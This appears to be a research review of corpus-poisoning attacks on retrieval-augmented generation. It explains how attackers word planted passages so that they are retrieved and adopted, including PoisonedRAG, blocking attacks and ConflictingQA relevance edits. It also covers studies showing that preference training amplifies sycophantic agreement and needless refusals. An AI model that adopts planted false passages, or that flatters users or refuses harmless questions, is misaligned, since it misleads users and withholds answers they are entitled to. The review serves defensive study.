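# How poisoned text is fitted to language models' learned preferences

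## How a retrieved passage comes to shape an answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a question-answering system looks up documents and a language model writes an answer from them. A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training, which has gaps and goes out of date. A RAG system adds a searchable collection of documents, the corpus, which its operators can update without retraining the model. Many corpora include text from outsiders, such as web pages, wiki articles, product reviews and forum posts, so someone who wants to change an answer can write a document for the system to find. Researchers call this corpus poisoning, and the planted text is a poisoned passage.

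A retrieved passage's effect on an answer depends in large part on how the attacker words it. A model may be more likely to act on a passage that repeats the question, claims that experts now agree, imitates a language model's prose or warns of danger. Preference-fitting means wording a passage to match such cues. One proposed explanation for their effect is that models came to favour this kind of text when they were trained to be helpful and harmless. Judging that explanation requires some knowledge of the steps between a document and an answer.

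### From question to answer

Take a harmless question: who wrote the theme music for *Mission: Impossible*? The answer is Lalo Schifrin. Before anyone asks, the operator has to prepare the corpus. As Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe the process, software cuts the documents into chunks, and an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. When the question arrives, the retriever turns it into a vector as well, scores every chunk by its similarity to the question, and keeps the best k:

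$$R_k(q, D) = \underset{d \in D}{\operatorname{arg\,top}_k}\; s(q,d), \qquad s(q,d) = \mathrm{sim}\big(E_Q(q),\, E_D(d)\big)$$

Here q is the question, D the corpus, and E_Q and E_D the encoders that produce the two vectors. The similarity measure is usually the vectors' dot product or the cosine of the angle between them. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which introduced the design, used two separate encoders and the dot product.

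The formula does not check whether a passage is true, and it sets no minimum score. With k at five, a new passage only has to score higher than the fifth-best passage already in the corpus to be retrieved, however large the corpus is. Some systems add a reranker, a second model that sorts the shortlist again more carefully, but it also ranks passages by relevance rather than truth.

Software then combines the operator's instructions, the retrieved passages and the question into a prompt, and the generator (the language model) writes an answer. If one of the five passages comes from an encyclopedia article on the theme, the answer will very likely be Schifrin. In their *PoisonedRAG* experiments, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) instructed the model to answer from the supplied passages and, if the answer was not there, to say that it did not know. A generator that repeats a false passage under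 such a prompt is partly following the operator's instructions, and any explanation that blames preference training has to be weighed against this simpler one.

### What the attacker can do

A threat model sets out what researchers assume an attacker knows and controls. Threat models in this field share the assumption that the attacker can add text to the corpus but cannot change the model, the retriever or the user's question. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) also assumes that the attacker can edit the planted document later but cannot remove or alter anyone else's. The genuine article on the *Mission: Impossible* theme therefore stays in the corpus, and the poisoned passage has to compete with it.

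Assumptions about the attacker's knowledge vary more. Zou and colleagues assume an attacker who can neither read the corpus nor query the generator. The attacker knows the retriever's parameters in their white-box setting, but in their black-box setting does not know them and cannot query the retriever. Shafran and colleagues let the attacker query the target system repeatedly and see its replies. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rules this out because repeated probing risks detection. Its attacker develops a document against a surrogate model that can be queried freely, then plants the document in a system the attacker has never seen before.

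Most of this work also assumes that the attacker knows the question in advance, which is reasonable for standard questionnaires but less so for open search. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, consider this the easier and less realistic case. They contrast it with an attacker who wants a claim, such as that a product is worth buying, to influence the answers to many questions whose wording the attacker can't predict.

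Attackers also differ in whether they want the system to give a particular wrong answer (for instance, that John Williams wrote the theme), which is a misleading attack, or to refuse or fail to answer a harmless question, which is a blocking attack. Shafran and colleagues tried to cause refusals on three grounds: that the system lacks the information, that an answer would be unsafe, or that an answer would be false or misleading. They point out that a refusal gives the user nothing to fact-check, and that language models refuse often enough that one more refusal goes unnoticed.

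### PoisonedRAG and the two conditions

Zou and colleagues presented PoisonedRAG as the first attack of its kind on RAG. Later work still starts from their analysis, which derived two conditions for a successful attack. The retriever must select the poisoned passage for the target question (the retrieval condition), and the generator must produce the attacker's answer when given that passage as context (the generation condition). These conditions can conflict. For example, the text most similar to a question is the question itself, which a retriever will rank very highly but which contains no answer.

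In this attack, each passage has two parts. The first is meant to get the passage retrieved. In the black-box version it is the question itself, and in the white-box version the attacker adjusts its words using the retriever's parameters. The second is a short paragraph, written by a language model, that asserts the false answer so that the generator will repeat it. The attacker checks that a model given only this paragraph returns the intended answer, and tries again if it does not.

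On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions with a corpus of about 2.7 million Wikipedia texts, poisoned texts containing only the question filled all five retrieved places but produced the false answer for only 3% of questions. Texts containing only the false paragraph filled about half of the places and produced the false answer for 69%. Texts that combined the two filled 96% of the places and produced it for 97%. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article, the paragraph alone filled nearly every place and produced the false answer every time, so adding the question did not help.

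These figures come from a design in which the attacker planted five differently worded passages for each question and the retriever returned five. As a result, the generator received hardly any genuine evidence in the black-box test on Natural Questions. Later attacks, including those of Shafran and colleagues and of Li and colleagues, use a single document per question. Most of the retrieved text is then genuine, which makes the generation condition much harder to meet.

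The generation condition requires a passage that is sufficient by itself. In principle, a passage could also work only in combination with a true one. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) tested this with 311 HotpotQA cases in which the false answer was supposed to follow only from a planted passage and a genuine one together. Meta's Llama-3-8B gave the false answer in 27 cases, but only seven of these needed both passages, and with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model none did. Poisoned passages usually seem to work on their own.

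### Attack success rate and adoption rate

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of targeted questions on which the attacker gets the intended result. It mixes two things. The retrieval rate is the share of questions for which the retriever selects the poisoned passage. The adoption rate is the share of cases in which the generator acts on the passage, counting only those in which it was among the retrieved texts. Roughly,

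$$\text{ASR} \approx \text{retrieval rate} \times \text{adoption rate}$$

If the retriever selects the passage for 80 questions in 100, and the generator acts on it in 40 of those 80, the ASR is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The second factor is the relevant one for preference-fitting, because a high ASR may only mean that the passage is easy to find.

The approximation breaks down in several situations, such as when a model gives the attacker's answer without any attack. Dahal and Xiong found the "attacker's" answer in 17 of 100 HotpotQA responses when the corpus was clean. When they planted one poisoned passage per question, the count rose to 60, of which 46 were new. When they removed the poisoned text and ran the questions again, the false answer disappeared in 45 of those 46. This removal test is a better guide to adoption than the raw total.

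Adoption also depends on the other passages retrieved. Zou and colleagues held the number of retrieved texts at five and varied how many were poisoned. On Natural Questions, attack success rose from 48% with one poisoned text to 76% with two and 100% with five. A retrieval rate that records only whether at least one poisoned passage was retrieved does not capture this difference. In *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had several attackers promote different false answers to the same question, and the success of black-box PoisonedRAG fell from 74% to 8%. Its passages also lost most of their places in the retrieved set, so both retrieval and adoption had fallen.

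One therefore cannot safely multiply a retrieval rate from one system by an adoption rate from another. Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, compared 432 configurations and found that retrieving more passages generally made a poisoned one more likely to appear among them, but the effect on answers depended on the retriever and the dataset. Chunking is a further complication, which *Confundo* (2026) raises as a problem with earlier attacks. Practical systems index pieces of documents, so the piece the retriever selects may lack the part written for the generator.

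Many studies count an attack as successful whenever the response contains the attacker's answer as a string, even if the model mentions the claim only to reject it. Zou and colleagues checked their results by hand and found only small differences, but Dahal and Xiong found a large one. In the HotpotQA test with one poisoned passage, string matching gave 60 successes, while a language model used as a judge classified only 35 responses as endorsing the false answer and nine as uncertain. The number of planted passages may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies, since a generator given both the true and the false claim is more likely to mention both.

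### Statements and instructions

The poisoned passages described so far are declarative, meaning that they state something false about the world. Prompt injection instead gives the model an instruction. For example, a paragraph crediting the *Mission: Impossible* theme to John Williams is declarative poison, while a line ordering the model to name John Williams whenever someone asks who wrote the theme is prompt injection. This is indirect prompt injection, because the instruction arrives through a document and not from the user.

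Researchers draw the boundary between poisoning and prompt injection in different places. Zou and colleagues contrast their attack with prompt injection, and note that detectors can catch injected instructions with high accuracy. Shafran and colleagues classify all RAG poisoning as indirect prompt injection, and divide it into "active" attacks, which contain explicit instructions, and "passive" ones, which do not. The mechanism matters more than the label, because developers can train a model to ignore commands in retrieved documents but not statements, which the documents are there to supply. Preference-fitting works through statements, although some cases are mixed. For example, a notice that certain facts are under legal restriction is worded as a statement but works almost like a command.

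### What preference training does

Preference training usually comes late in a model's development, after it has learned to predict text and to follow instructions. Raters see a prompt and two responses to it, and choose the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It assigns each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and the Bradley–Terry formula turns two scores into a probability that a rater prefers the first response:

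$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the choices that raters actually made come out as probable as possible. (The formula is a general tool for ranking from paired contests; Chen and colleagues use it to rank rival poisoning methods.) In the last stage, developers optimise the language model π to produce responses that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with:

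$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL term measures how far the new model's responses diverge from those of the starting model, π_ref, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that divergence. Some methods fit the language model directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model, and some use an AI system as the rater.

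"Helpful" and "harmless" describe what the raters reward. A helpful response does what the user asked, clearly and, as far as the rater can tell, correctly. A harmless response avoids abuse and does not help with anything dangerous. The two standards can conflict, since a refusal may be harmless but unhelpful. Neither standard directly measures whether a document in the prompt is genuine.

Moreover, the comparisons used in preference training are between responses. Typically no rater has chosen between an encyclopedia article on the *Mission: Impossible* theme and a forged one. A generator can still show a measurable tendency to favor one kind of passage. To test for this, researchers can give it two conflicting passages, swap their order to cancel any effect of position, repeat this over many questions and count which kind of passage its answers follow. The count can show that the tendency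 exists, but it doesn't show whether the model acquired it from preference training. It could also have come from the text the model first learned to predict, from training on instructions, or from an instruction in the prompt to rely on the passages. To attribute the tendency to preference training, researchers would need to test the same model on the same passages before and after that stage.

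## Whether preference training creates the preferences that attackers use

Few researchers have compared how one model uses the same passages before and after preference training, and those who have used mostly small models. The case for blaming preference training therefore rests largely on a chain of steps. Raters choose responses with certain surface features, such as length, confidence, citations, agreement and tidy formatting, more often than the content deserves. The reward model learns to score those features highly, and optimisation makes the language model write that way. The last proposed step is that the model then relies more on retrieved passages with the same features. The evidence for the earlier steps is fairly good, but there is little evidence for the last one, which attackers depend on.

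### From raters to reward models

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested what reward models favour by building pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature. A language model rewrote an answer to add, say, list formatting or needless jargon, then rewrote the result without it, so that both versions came from the same process. Four reward models and three commercial language models acting as judges compared the versions, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The models favoured the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs and the wordier version in 60.1%. Across the five features tested, the models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. The reward models disagreed more than 50% of the time on jargon and vagueness but only about 15% of the time on lists, which people also liked.

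These biases seem to come from the training data, though not simply because raters like padded answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the comparisons used to train the four reward models. When only one response used a list, raters chose that response 65.5% of the time. Yet on the controlled pairs, people's choices had a slight negative correlation with the added features (−0.12 on average), while those of a strong reward model had a positive one (+0.36). Perhaps raters often choose organised answers because they are also better, and the reward model learns to score the list itself highly. Adding training pairs in which the response with the exaggerated feature lost reduced disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, so the comparisons do shape the bias, although most of the disagreement remained.

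*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists other biases that researchers have found in reward models, including biases towards overconfident wording, agreement with the user and invented supporting details. It focuses on how correcting one bias can push training towards another. A length penalty, for example, is most likely to push training towards agreement and expressed confidence.

### From reward to the model's own writing

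Optimisation can turn a small bias in the reward into a large change in behaviour. The objective of preference training, which is reward minus a penalty for drift, has an exact solution if one assumes that the model can learn any distribution over responses:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the starting model agrees with a mistaken user in 20% of its responses, every agreeing response scores one point more than every correcting one, and β is 1. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by e, about 2.7, which raises the rate to 40%. A starting rate of 1% rises to less than 3%, because this kind of training amplifies what the model already does some of the time.

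Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved the general version in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. A behaviour becomes more common exactly when it covaries positively with the exponential term in the formula across the starting model's responses. In their experiments, rewards often favoured agreement over correction, and behaviour shifted toward agreement. They describe the earlier evidence that preference training increases sycophancy (agreement with users who are wrong) as mostly observational.

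Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, changed the preference data and measured how often models abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. They used factual questions that every model in the study answered correctly before the objection. OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published a version from each training stage, switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example responses. The rate was 32% after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the model directly to comparisons. In roughly half of the DPO data, a large model had written every preferred response and a very small one every rejected response. Training on that kind of data alone gave a rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected labels gave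 0.6%.

Among those comparisons, Blank and colleagues found only 11 in which a user made a factual correction, and none that showed sycophantic agreement. A model can evidently learn a habit that no single comparison shows. But preference training does not always have this effect. The official DPO stage of another open model, Tülu-3-8B, slightly lowered the rate. When the researchers retrained that model on data made the same way as OLMo's, the rate more than doubled.

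All of this concerns agreement with the user. A model that changes its answer when a user objects won't necessarily do so when a retrieved passage contradicts it.

### Judging a response and relying on a source

The closest evidence on how style affects models comes from language models used as judges to score other models' responses. In *Turning Bias into Bugs*, Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026) edited answers to change their style, such as length or tone, but not their meaning. They tested five judges and used each judge's scores to choose further edits. The edited answer outscored the original in more than 65% of cases, and scores rose by one to two points on a nine-point scale. Because their search keeps the best of repeated attempts, these figures measure what a persistent attacker can achieve, which is more than the average effect of a style change.

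All five judges gave higher scores to longer answers and to answers with more italics, but they shared few other preferences. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave higher scores to answers with more special characters, while o3-mini gave them lower scores. Answers that Yang and colleagues had tuned to one judge often failed to raise another's score. Developers use different preference data, which could explain the variation, but the result is evidence against the idea that helpfulness training gives every model the same preferences.

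*BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for such biases. A language model rewrote the wrong answer in a pair to give it a candidate feature, such as an air of novelty, while trying to leave the outcome unchanged. The researchers then checked whether the judge chose the wrong answer more often. Across seven open models, the error rate rose by an average of 6.9 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 41.7% to 52.5%, slightly worse than guessing. However, the average covers only features that had already raised the error rate on the same test set, so it overstates the effect of a typical feature. One of the biases found, a preference for answers that match a source text exactly, is relevant to retrieval. Training a judge with DPO on comparisons built from the discovered biases made it less biased, so preference training can reduce these tendencies as well as instil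 them.

Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, trained one model to write instructions for another, using a judge's score for the second model's answers as the reward. On a ten-point scale, the scores of three answering models rose by 0.64, 0.35 and 0.16. Some of the increase may reflect better answers, since the answering model wrote a new response each time. Adding text to a finished answer had little effect. An invented book citation changed the three scores by +0.11, +0.08 and −0.06, and a sentence claiming that most people gave the answer top marks changed them by +0.03, +0.02 and −0.04. Most of these changes are no larger than the variation between runs.

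Even a strong bias in a judge may not carry over to a generator, because the two have different tasks. A judge decides which response is better, and clear writing is arguably part of that. If a generator is asked who wrote the *Mission: Impossible* theme, it can take Lalo Schifrin's name from a clumsy paragraph and put it into a polished sentence.

Two other works support keeping the tasks apart. *Task Matters* (2025) held a model's knowledge constant and varied the task. Conflicts between a passage and the model's memory did a lot of harm on tasks that needed much knowledge but little on others. The paper also warns that a judge's own knowledge can bias its verdicts. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites research in which assertive wording made models follow a passage more often in controlled tests but had almost no correlation with their use of real documents. If confident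 wording affected generators as it does reward models, one would expect a clearer effect with real documents.

### Explanations that need no preference training

A generator may adopt a well-written poisoned passage for simpler reasons. Models tend to follow whatever is in the prompt. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* describes tests of six models on questions they could answer from memory. When researchers put a passage before the question, the models stopped giving the remembered answer in more than 60% of cases, even when the passage was irrelevant. Instruction tuning can strengthen this tendency. In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues found that models trained on examples with supporting text attended more to the text in the prompt and relied less on memory. Operators also often tell the generator to answer only from the retrieved passages,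 as Zou and colleagues did.

Relevance may explain much of the rest. A model can easily use a passage that repeats the question and states an answer, whatever style the model prefers. In experiments with ConflictingQA, which pairs disputed questions with web pages that disagree, relevance mattered more to models than signs of credibility such as scientific references.

The tendency could also come from pretraining, when the model learned to predict text. Most documents are self-consistent, so after a paragraph names John Williams as the composer of the theme, "Williams" is a likely continuation wherever the composer comes up again. If this is the main cause, models should follow false passages before any instruction tuning or preference training.

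### One model before and after training

They do, at least in the three small models tested in *Rewired or Gated* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026). The researchers compared each base model, which has had only pretraining, with its developer's instruction-tuned version. They presented a false claim, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball, either as one sentence or as a short passage with supporting details. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model followed the false text.

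| Model | Bare sentence, base | Bare sentence, tuned | Detailed passage, base | Detailed passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5 | 26.3 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5 | 22.0 | 100.0 | 87.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0 | 36.9 | 99.7 | 99.2 |

The base models followed the detailed falsehood almost every time, so its success did not depend on later training. Tuning made the models much more resistant to the bare sentence and made none of them more likely to adopt a falsehood. But it also increased the effect of wording. In the Llama model, the added detail raised adoption by 31 points before tuning and by 69 points after. An attacker targeting the tuned model therefore has more to gain from writing the passage well, even though tuning lowered adoption overall.

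The experiment can't show that preference training caused this change, because a developer's tuned model has usually been through several kinds of training. It also doesn't isolate the effect of supporting detail, because the longer passages, unlike the bare sentences, repeated the false answer several times and ended in a question-and-answer format. Pandere and colleagues ran the tuned models without their usual chat format and gave them no genuine passage alongside the false one.

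In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) instruction-tuned three models of about seven billion parameters and repeatedly tested them during tuning on passages that contradicted what they had memorised. On average, Llama2-7B gave the passage's answer about 30% of the time at first, 60% at its peak and about 35% later. Its scores on standard benchmarks kept improving during the decline. The same rise and fall appeared in all three model families and with three tuning datasets.

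Goyal and colleagues traced the fall in reliance on the passage to training examples whose context repeats something the model already knows. Early in training, the largest errors come from examples that the model cannot answer without the context, so training teaches it to rely on the context. Once the model handles those, it can reduce its remaining error on the redundant examples by answering from memory, and it relies on context less. They ruled out two other causes, facts that overlapped with the test and training examples without a context, because reliance still fell when they removed either.

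Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, also found that after SFT, models were worse at using text supplied by the user. Examples that depended on such text were rare in the three tuning datasets they examined. Instruction tuning is meant to make models more helpful, but in these experiments too much of it, or the wrong mix of examples, made them less inclined to follow a document. This gives some reason to doubt that helpfulness training in general makes models easier to poison, though neither study tested preference training.

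*Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest to testing that stage. It measured, after each stage of training, how features of a passage affected whether four models used it. SFT gave all four models the same sensitivities. DPO often returned these roughly to their earlier level, but in Llama-3.1-8B it strengthened the sensitivity to word overlap between passage and question. The direction of the change broadly depended on whether the chosen responses in the DPO data had more of the feature than the rejected ones. This is what one would expect if models carry preferences over from responses to passages, but it is only a correlation across a few models, and preference training was adjusting sensitivities that SFT had already created.

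SFT also had a larger effect than DPO in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), which tested whether OLMo-2-7B could recall information from its prompt. The model failed in 194 of 400 cases before SFT, 58 after it, 49 after DPO and 48 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The test did not involve false passages, so it measures how well the model can use a prompt more than how readily it accepts what the prompt says.

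Preference training can make models much more likely to follow a passage when the comparisons reward doing so. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, used DPO to reward answers taken from passages that contradicted the model's memory. Among answers that matched either the passage or memory, the share matching the passage rose by 36 to 60 percentage points in five models on questions like those in the training data. The gain carried over poorly to a different test, where the smallest model improved by only 9 points, compared with 38 on the original type of question. Reinforcement learning that mostly rewarded correct answers to ordinary questions had little effect.

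Gupta and Gupta also looked for the source of the gain inside the model. Before DPO training, they estimated a direction in the model's activations that separated cases where it followed the passage from cases where it followed its memory. Subtracting this direction from the smallest DPO-trained model removed most of the gain, and adding it to the model before DPO reproduced about a third of it. DPO therefore seems to have strengthened an existing mechanism, though that mechanism may have come from earlier instruction tuning rather than pretraining.

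Larger commercial systems differ too. In *RAGSTRESS*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) gave five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek R1, documents with deliberate errors. A model's accuracy without retrieval did not predict how well it withstood the errors, so knowing more facts is evidently not enough protection. Differences in training are a plausible cause, but comparing finished models cannot show which stage of training is responsible.

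### Helpfulness and harmlessness considered separately

For helpfulness, the strong claim that preference training creates the preferences attackers use is probably wrong. Models follow fluent false passages right after pretraining, and instruction tuning can make them more resistant to false text. A weaker claim is plausible, that SFT makes a generator sensitive to particular cues and preference training then strengthens or weakens that sensitivity, depending on the comparisons used. The difference matters more to a defender than to an attacker, who only needs the cue to work. Rebalancing the preference data may reduce a sensitivity to word overlap, but it is unlikely to remove a tendency, present since pretraining, to accept coherent text as true.

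Harmlessness is linked more directly to training. Raters reward refusals of dangerous requests, so preference training makes refusal itself more probable, and a preference about what the model writes doesn't have to carry over to what it reads. A blocking attack only needs the model to react to signs of danger in a document as it would to a dangerous question, and Li and colleagues based their attack on that possibility. The amplification formula also applies here. If the reward model scores a needless refusal above an answer that looks risky, optimisation will make needless refusals more common.

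Even so, preference training may not be the only cause, since developers also include refusals among the examples for SFT. The comparison of base and tuned models by Pandere and colleagues offers only weak evidence. After tuning, Gemma gave neither the true nor the false answer on 48 of 870 prompts, up from 0. But the prompts were about subjects such as sport and capital cities, and the test counted any short continuation that contained neither answer, so probably few of the 48 were refusals on safety grounds.

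## Matching the question's words and offering a ready answer

The simplest way to fit a passage to a question is to reuse the question's words and answer it outright. For the question "Who wrote the theme music for *Mission: Impossible*?", a direct poisoned passage would read, "John Williams wrote the theme music for *Mission: Impossible*." An indirect one might read, "Among the early television work of John Williams was the tune that opens each episode of the 1966 spy series about the Impossible Missions Force."

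The direct and oblique passages make the same false claim, but the direct one is much closer to the question's wording. Jaccard similarity, a common measure of word overlap, divides the number of distinct words two texts share by the total number of distinct words across them. Compared with the question, the direct passage scores 7/10, or 0.70, and the oblique one scores 2/27, or 0.07.

The retriever should therefore rank the direct passage higher. The gap should be large with a sparse retriever such as BM25, which scores passages by the words they share with the question. It should be smaller with a dense retriever, which compares vectors and may place "the tune that opens each episode" close to "theme music". To test whether the generator also favours the direct passage, researchers have to put the passages into the prompt themselves, so that retrieval can't affect the result.

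### The ConflictingQA experiment

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, did this with real web pages that disagree. Their dataset, ConflictingQA, consists of yes-or-no questions such as whether aspartame causes cancer or whether bees are the most important pollinators. GPT-4 wrote the questions category by category to keep them varied. For each question, the researchers turned both answers into statements, searched Google for each and collected the top 20 results. Two language models labelled the position each page took, and the researchers kept only pages on which the two agreed. From each page they took the 512-token passage (a few hundred words) most similar to the question. For Llama 2 Chat, one of the five models tested, this left 238 questions and 2,208 passages.

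In each trial, a model read one passage supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", and had to choose an answer using only those two texts. A passage's win rate is the share of its trials in which the model gave the passage's answer. For a passage supporting "yes",

$$\mathrm{WR}(p_{\text{yes}}, q) = \mathbb{E}_{p \sim \mathcal{P}_{q,\text{no}}}\big[\mathbb{1}[f(p_{\text{yes}}, p, q) = \text{yes}]\big]$$

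Here q is the question, 𝒫 with the subscript "q,no" is the set of passages supporting "no", and f is the model's answer. The indicator 𝟙 is one when that answer is "yes" and zero otherwise. The researchers ran every pair in both orders, so that no passage gained from coming first, and required at least five different opponents per passage. The win rate, in effect an adoption rate for a contest between two passages, is 75% if a passage meets six opponents in both orders and the model gives the answer it supports in nine of the 12 trials.

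Wan and colleagues first looked for features that correlated with a high win rate. Readability and the number of different words did not, while fluency and positive sentiment correlated weakly in some models. Similarity between the passage and the question, measured by a retriever's embedding model, correlated strongly with win rate in every model except GPT-4. The GPT-4 result is weak evidence that stronger models lack this tendency, because it came from only 38 samples, compared with at least 242 for every other model.

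A correlation could arise simply because pages close to the question also argue their case better. The researchers therefore edited the "yes" passages and measured how the win rate changed. As a control, they added a line thanking the reader, which has almost no bearing on style or relevance. Four edits made the text more relevant:

- an opening sentence saying that the text is about the question
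- one added sentence that makes the answer obvious
- extra sentences containing keywords from the question
- a rewrite that emphasises whatever bears on the question

These edits raised the win rate substantially compared with the control. Edits to style and credibility had a neutral or negative effect. They included adding scientific references, an author's contact details or more background, and making the tone more confident, technical or objective.

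The opening sentence is the most striking case because it contains neither evidence nor an answer. The sentence that makes the answer obvious tests directness instead. Wan and colleagues class both as relevance, but an attacker may gain from only one of them.

*MillStone* (2025), which tests how readily models change their opinions, criticises ConflictingQA's prompts because their wording may push models towards one answer. This would affect the raw win rates more than the measured effects of the edits, since the edited and control passages were tested with the same questions. A more important limit is that the models had to pick a side, whereas in practice a system can report that sources disagree.

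Signs of credibility may still have some effect, despite the result for references. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o correct evidence for science questions in stronger and weaker versions, for instance from a reputable or an anonymous source. The stronger versions raised the models' stated confidence but did not always make their answers more accurate. Credibility may affect how sure a model sounds more than which answer it gives. *MillStone* also cites research in which adding statistics and quotations raised a text's rank in search engines that use language models, but a higher rank doesn't show that the text persuaded the model.

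When Wan and colleagues asked models to rate the credibility of single pages from one to five, the ratings had little relation to the win rates. An operator who asks a model which passages it would find convincing will probably not learn which ones change its answers.

### Stating the answer plainly

*Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect of directness better. The researchers first asked six models questions without evidence to find the answers the models remembered. They then supplied evidence for a different answer and had each model choose between the remembered answer, the new one and "uncertain". Direct evidence was a single sentence stating the new answer. Indirect evidence also supported the new answer but added details, such as the title and date of a television series' first episode. The table shows how often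 three of the models chose the new answer on Natural Questions, in per cent.

| Evidence | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct sentence | 49.2 | 59.4 | 63.7 |
| Two indirect sentences | 53.7 | 67.9 | 77.8 |
| One direct, one indirect | 66.1 | 80.9 | 82.3 |
| Three indirect sentences | 58.6 | 71.3 | 80.9 |
| One direct, two indirect | 69.7 | 83.9 | 85.5 |

At equal length, evidence that included a plain statement of the answer did better than detail alone, by 11 to 13 points in GPT-4 and Claude. Restating the answer did better still. On a slightly larger set of questions, GPT-4 accepted the answer in 87% of cases and Claude in 93% when a direct sentence was followed by two paraphrases, compared with 81% and 88% when the same sentence appeared three times. The two Llama 2 models accepted the new answer more than 92% of the time whatever the wording, which left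 little room for wording to make a difference.

When GPT-4 resisted a single direct sentence, it mostly kept its remembered answer. Claude mostly chose "uncertain" instead and almost never fell back on memory. Fuller wording therefore mainly reduced how often Claude chose "uncertain". Neither model was given a competing passage, so these figures are probably higher than an attacker would achieve against genuine evidence.

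Completeness helps too, at least when the evidence is true. When Kim and colleagues removed about half the sentences from correct evidence for science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 91.5% to 82%. With no evidence, it was 73%. Some of the removed sentences presumably contained the answer, and a retrieved chunk can lack the answer too. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) compared retrieved passages, which could break off mid-sentence, with complete passages of about the same length written by a language model. On Natural Questions, the model-written passages also shared more words with the question (a Jaccard similarity of 0.19, compared with 0.12 for the retrieved passages). An attacker who has a model write a short paragraph for a known question gains both completeness and word overlap over a genuine chunk, even if the generator has no preference for a model's style.

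### Later tests

Later work gives clearer support for restating an answer than for sharing the question's words. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) extended the ConflictingQA approach to 1,635 questions with about nine passages each, and tested four models, including Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-32B. In one experiment, all the passages opposed the model's initial answer. Paraphrases of a single passage changed the answer more often (70% to 77% of cases) than passages from different sources did (63% to 68%). But when passages from different sources did change the answer, it took fewer of them, 1.4 on average compared with about two paraphrases.

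The evidence on shared words is mixed. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) found that the similarity between real claims and the evidence retrieved for them correlated only weakly with a Llama model's use of that evidence. The correlation was stronger in ConflictQA, an artificial dataset unrelated to ConflictingQA. The paper concludes that similarity to the question cannot by itself predict whether a model will use a real document.

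In *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, models increasingly preferred passages that shared the question's words, but this did not make them more accurate, which suggests that they were using word overlap as a shortcut. Preference training had a less consistent effect when the models checked real claims than when they answered questions.

Wan and colleagues' result therefore holds in part. In question answering, a passage has more influence on many models when its wording makes its relevance to the question clear. Giving a plain answer increases that influence in every model where an increase was possible. Word overlap alone is a much less reliable cue with real documents. None of these tests included the leading models of late 2026.

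### Why removing the question did not weaken PoisonedRAG

If Wan and colleagues' result applied directly to PoisonedRAG, removing the question from the front of its passages should make the generator less likely to adopt the false claim. Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025) tried this in *GRADA* while developing a defence that compares retrieved passages with one another. They used one poisoned passage per question, not five, and placed it either first or in the middle of the retrieved texts. The table shows attack success rates in per cent. MS MARCO is a collection of questions that people typed into a search engine.

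| Poisoned passage | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, with the question | 59 | 56 | 48 | 54.3 |
| First, without it | 66 | 61 | 51 | 59.3 |
| Middle, with the question | 59 | 54 | 37 | 50.0 |
| Middle, without it | 63 | 51 | 34 | 49.3 |

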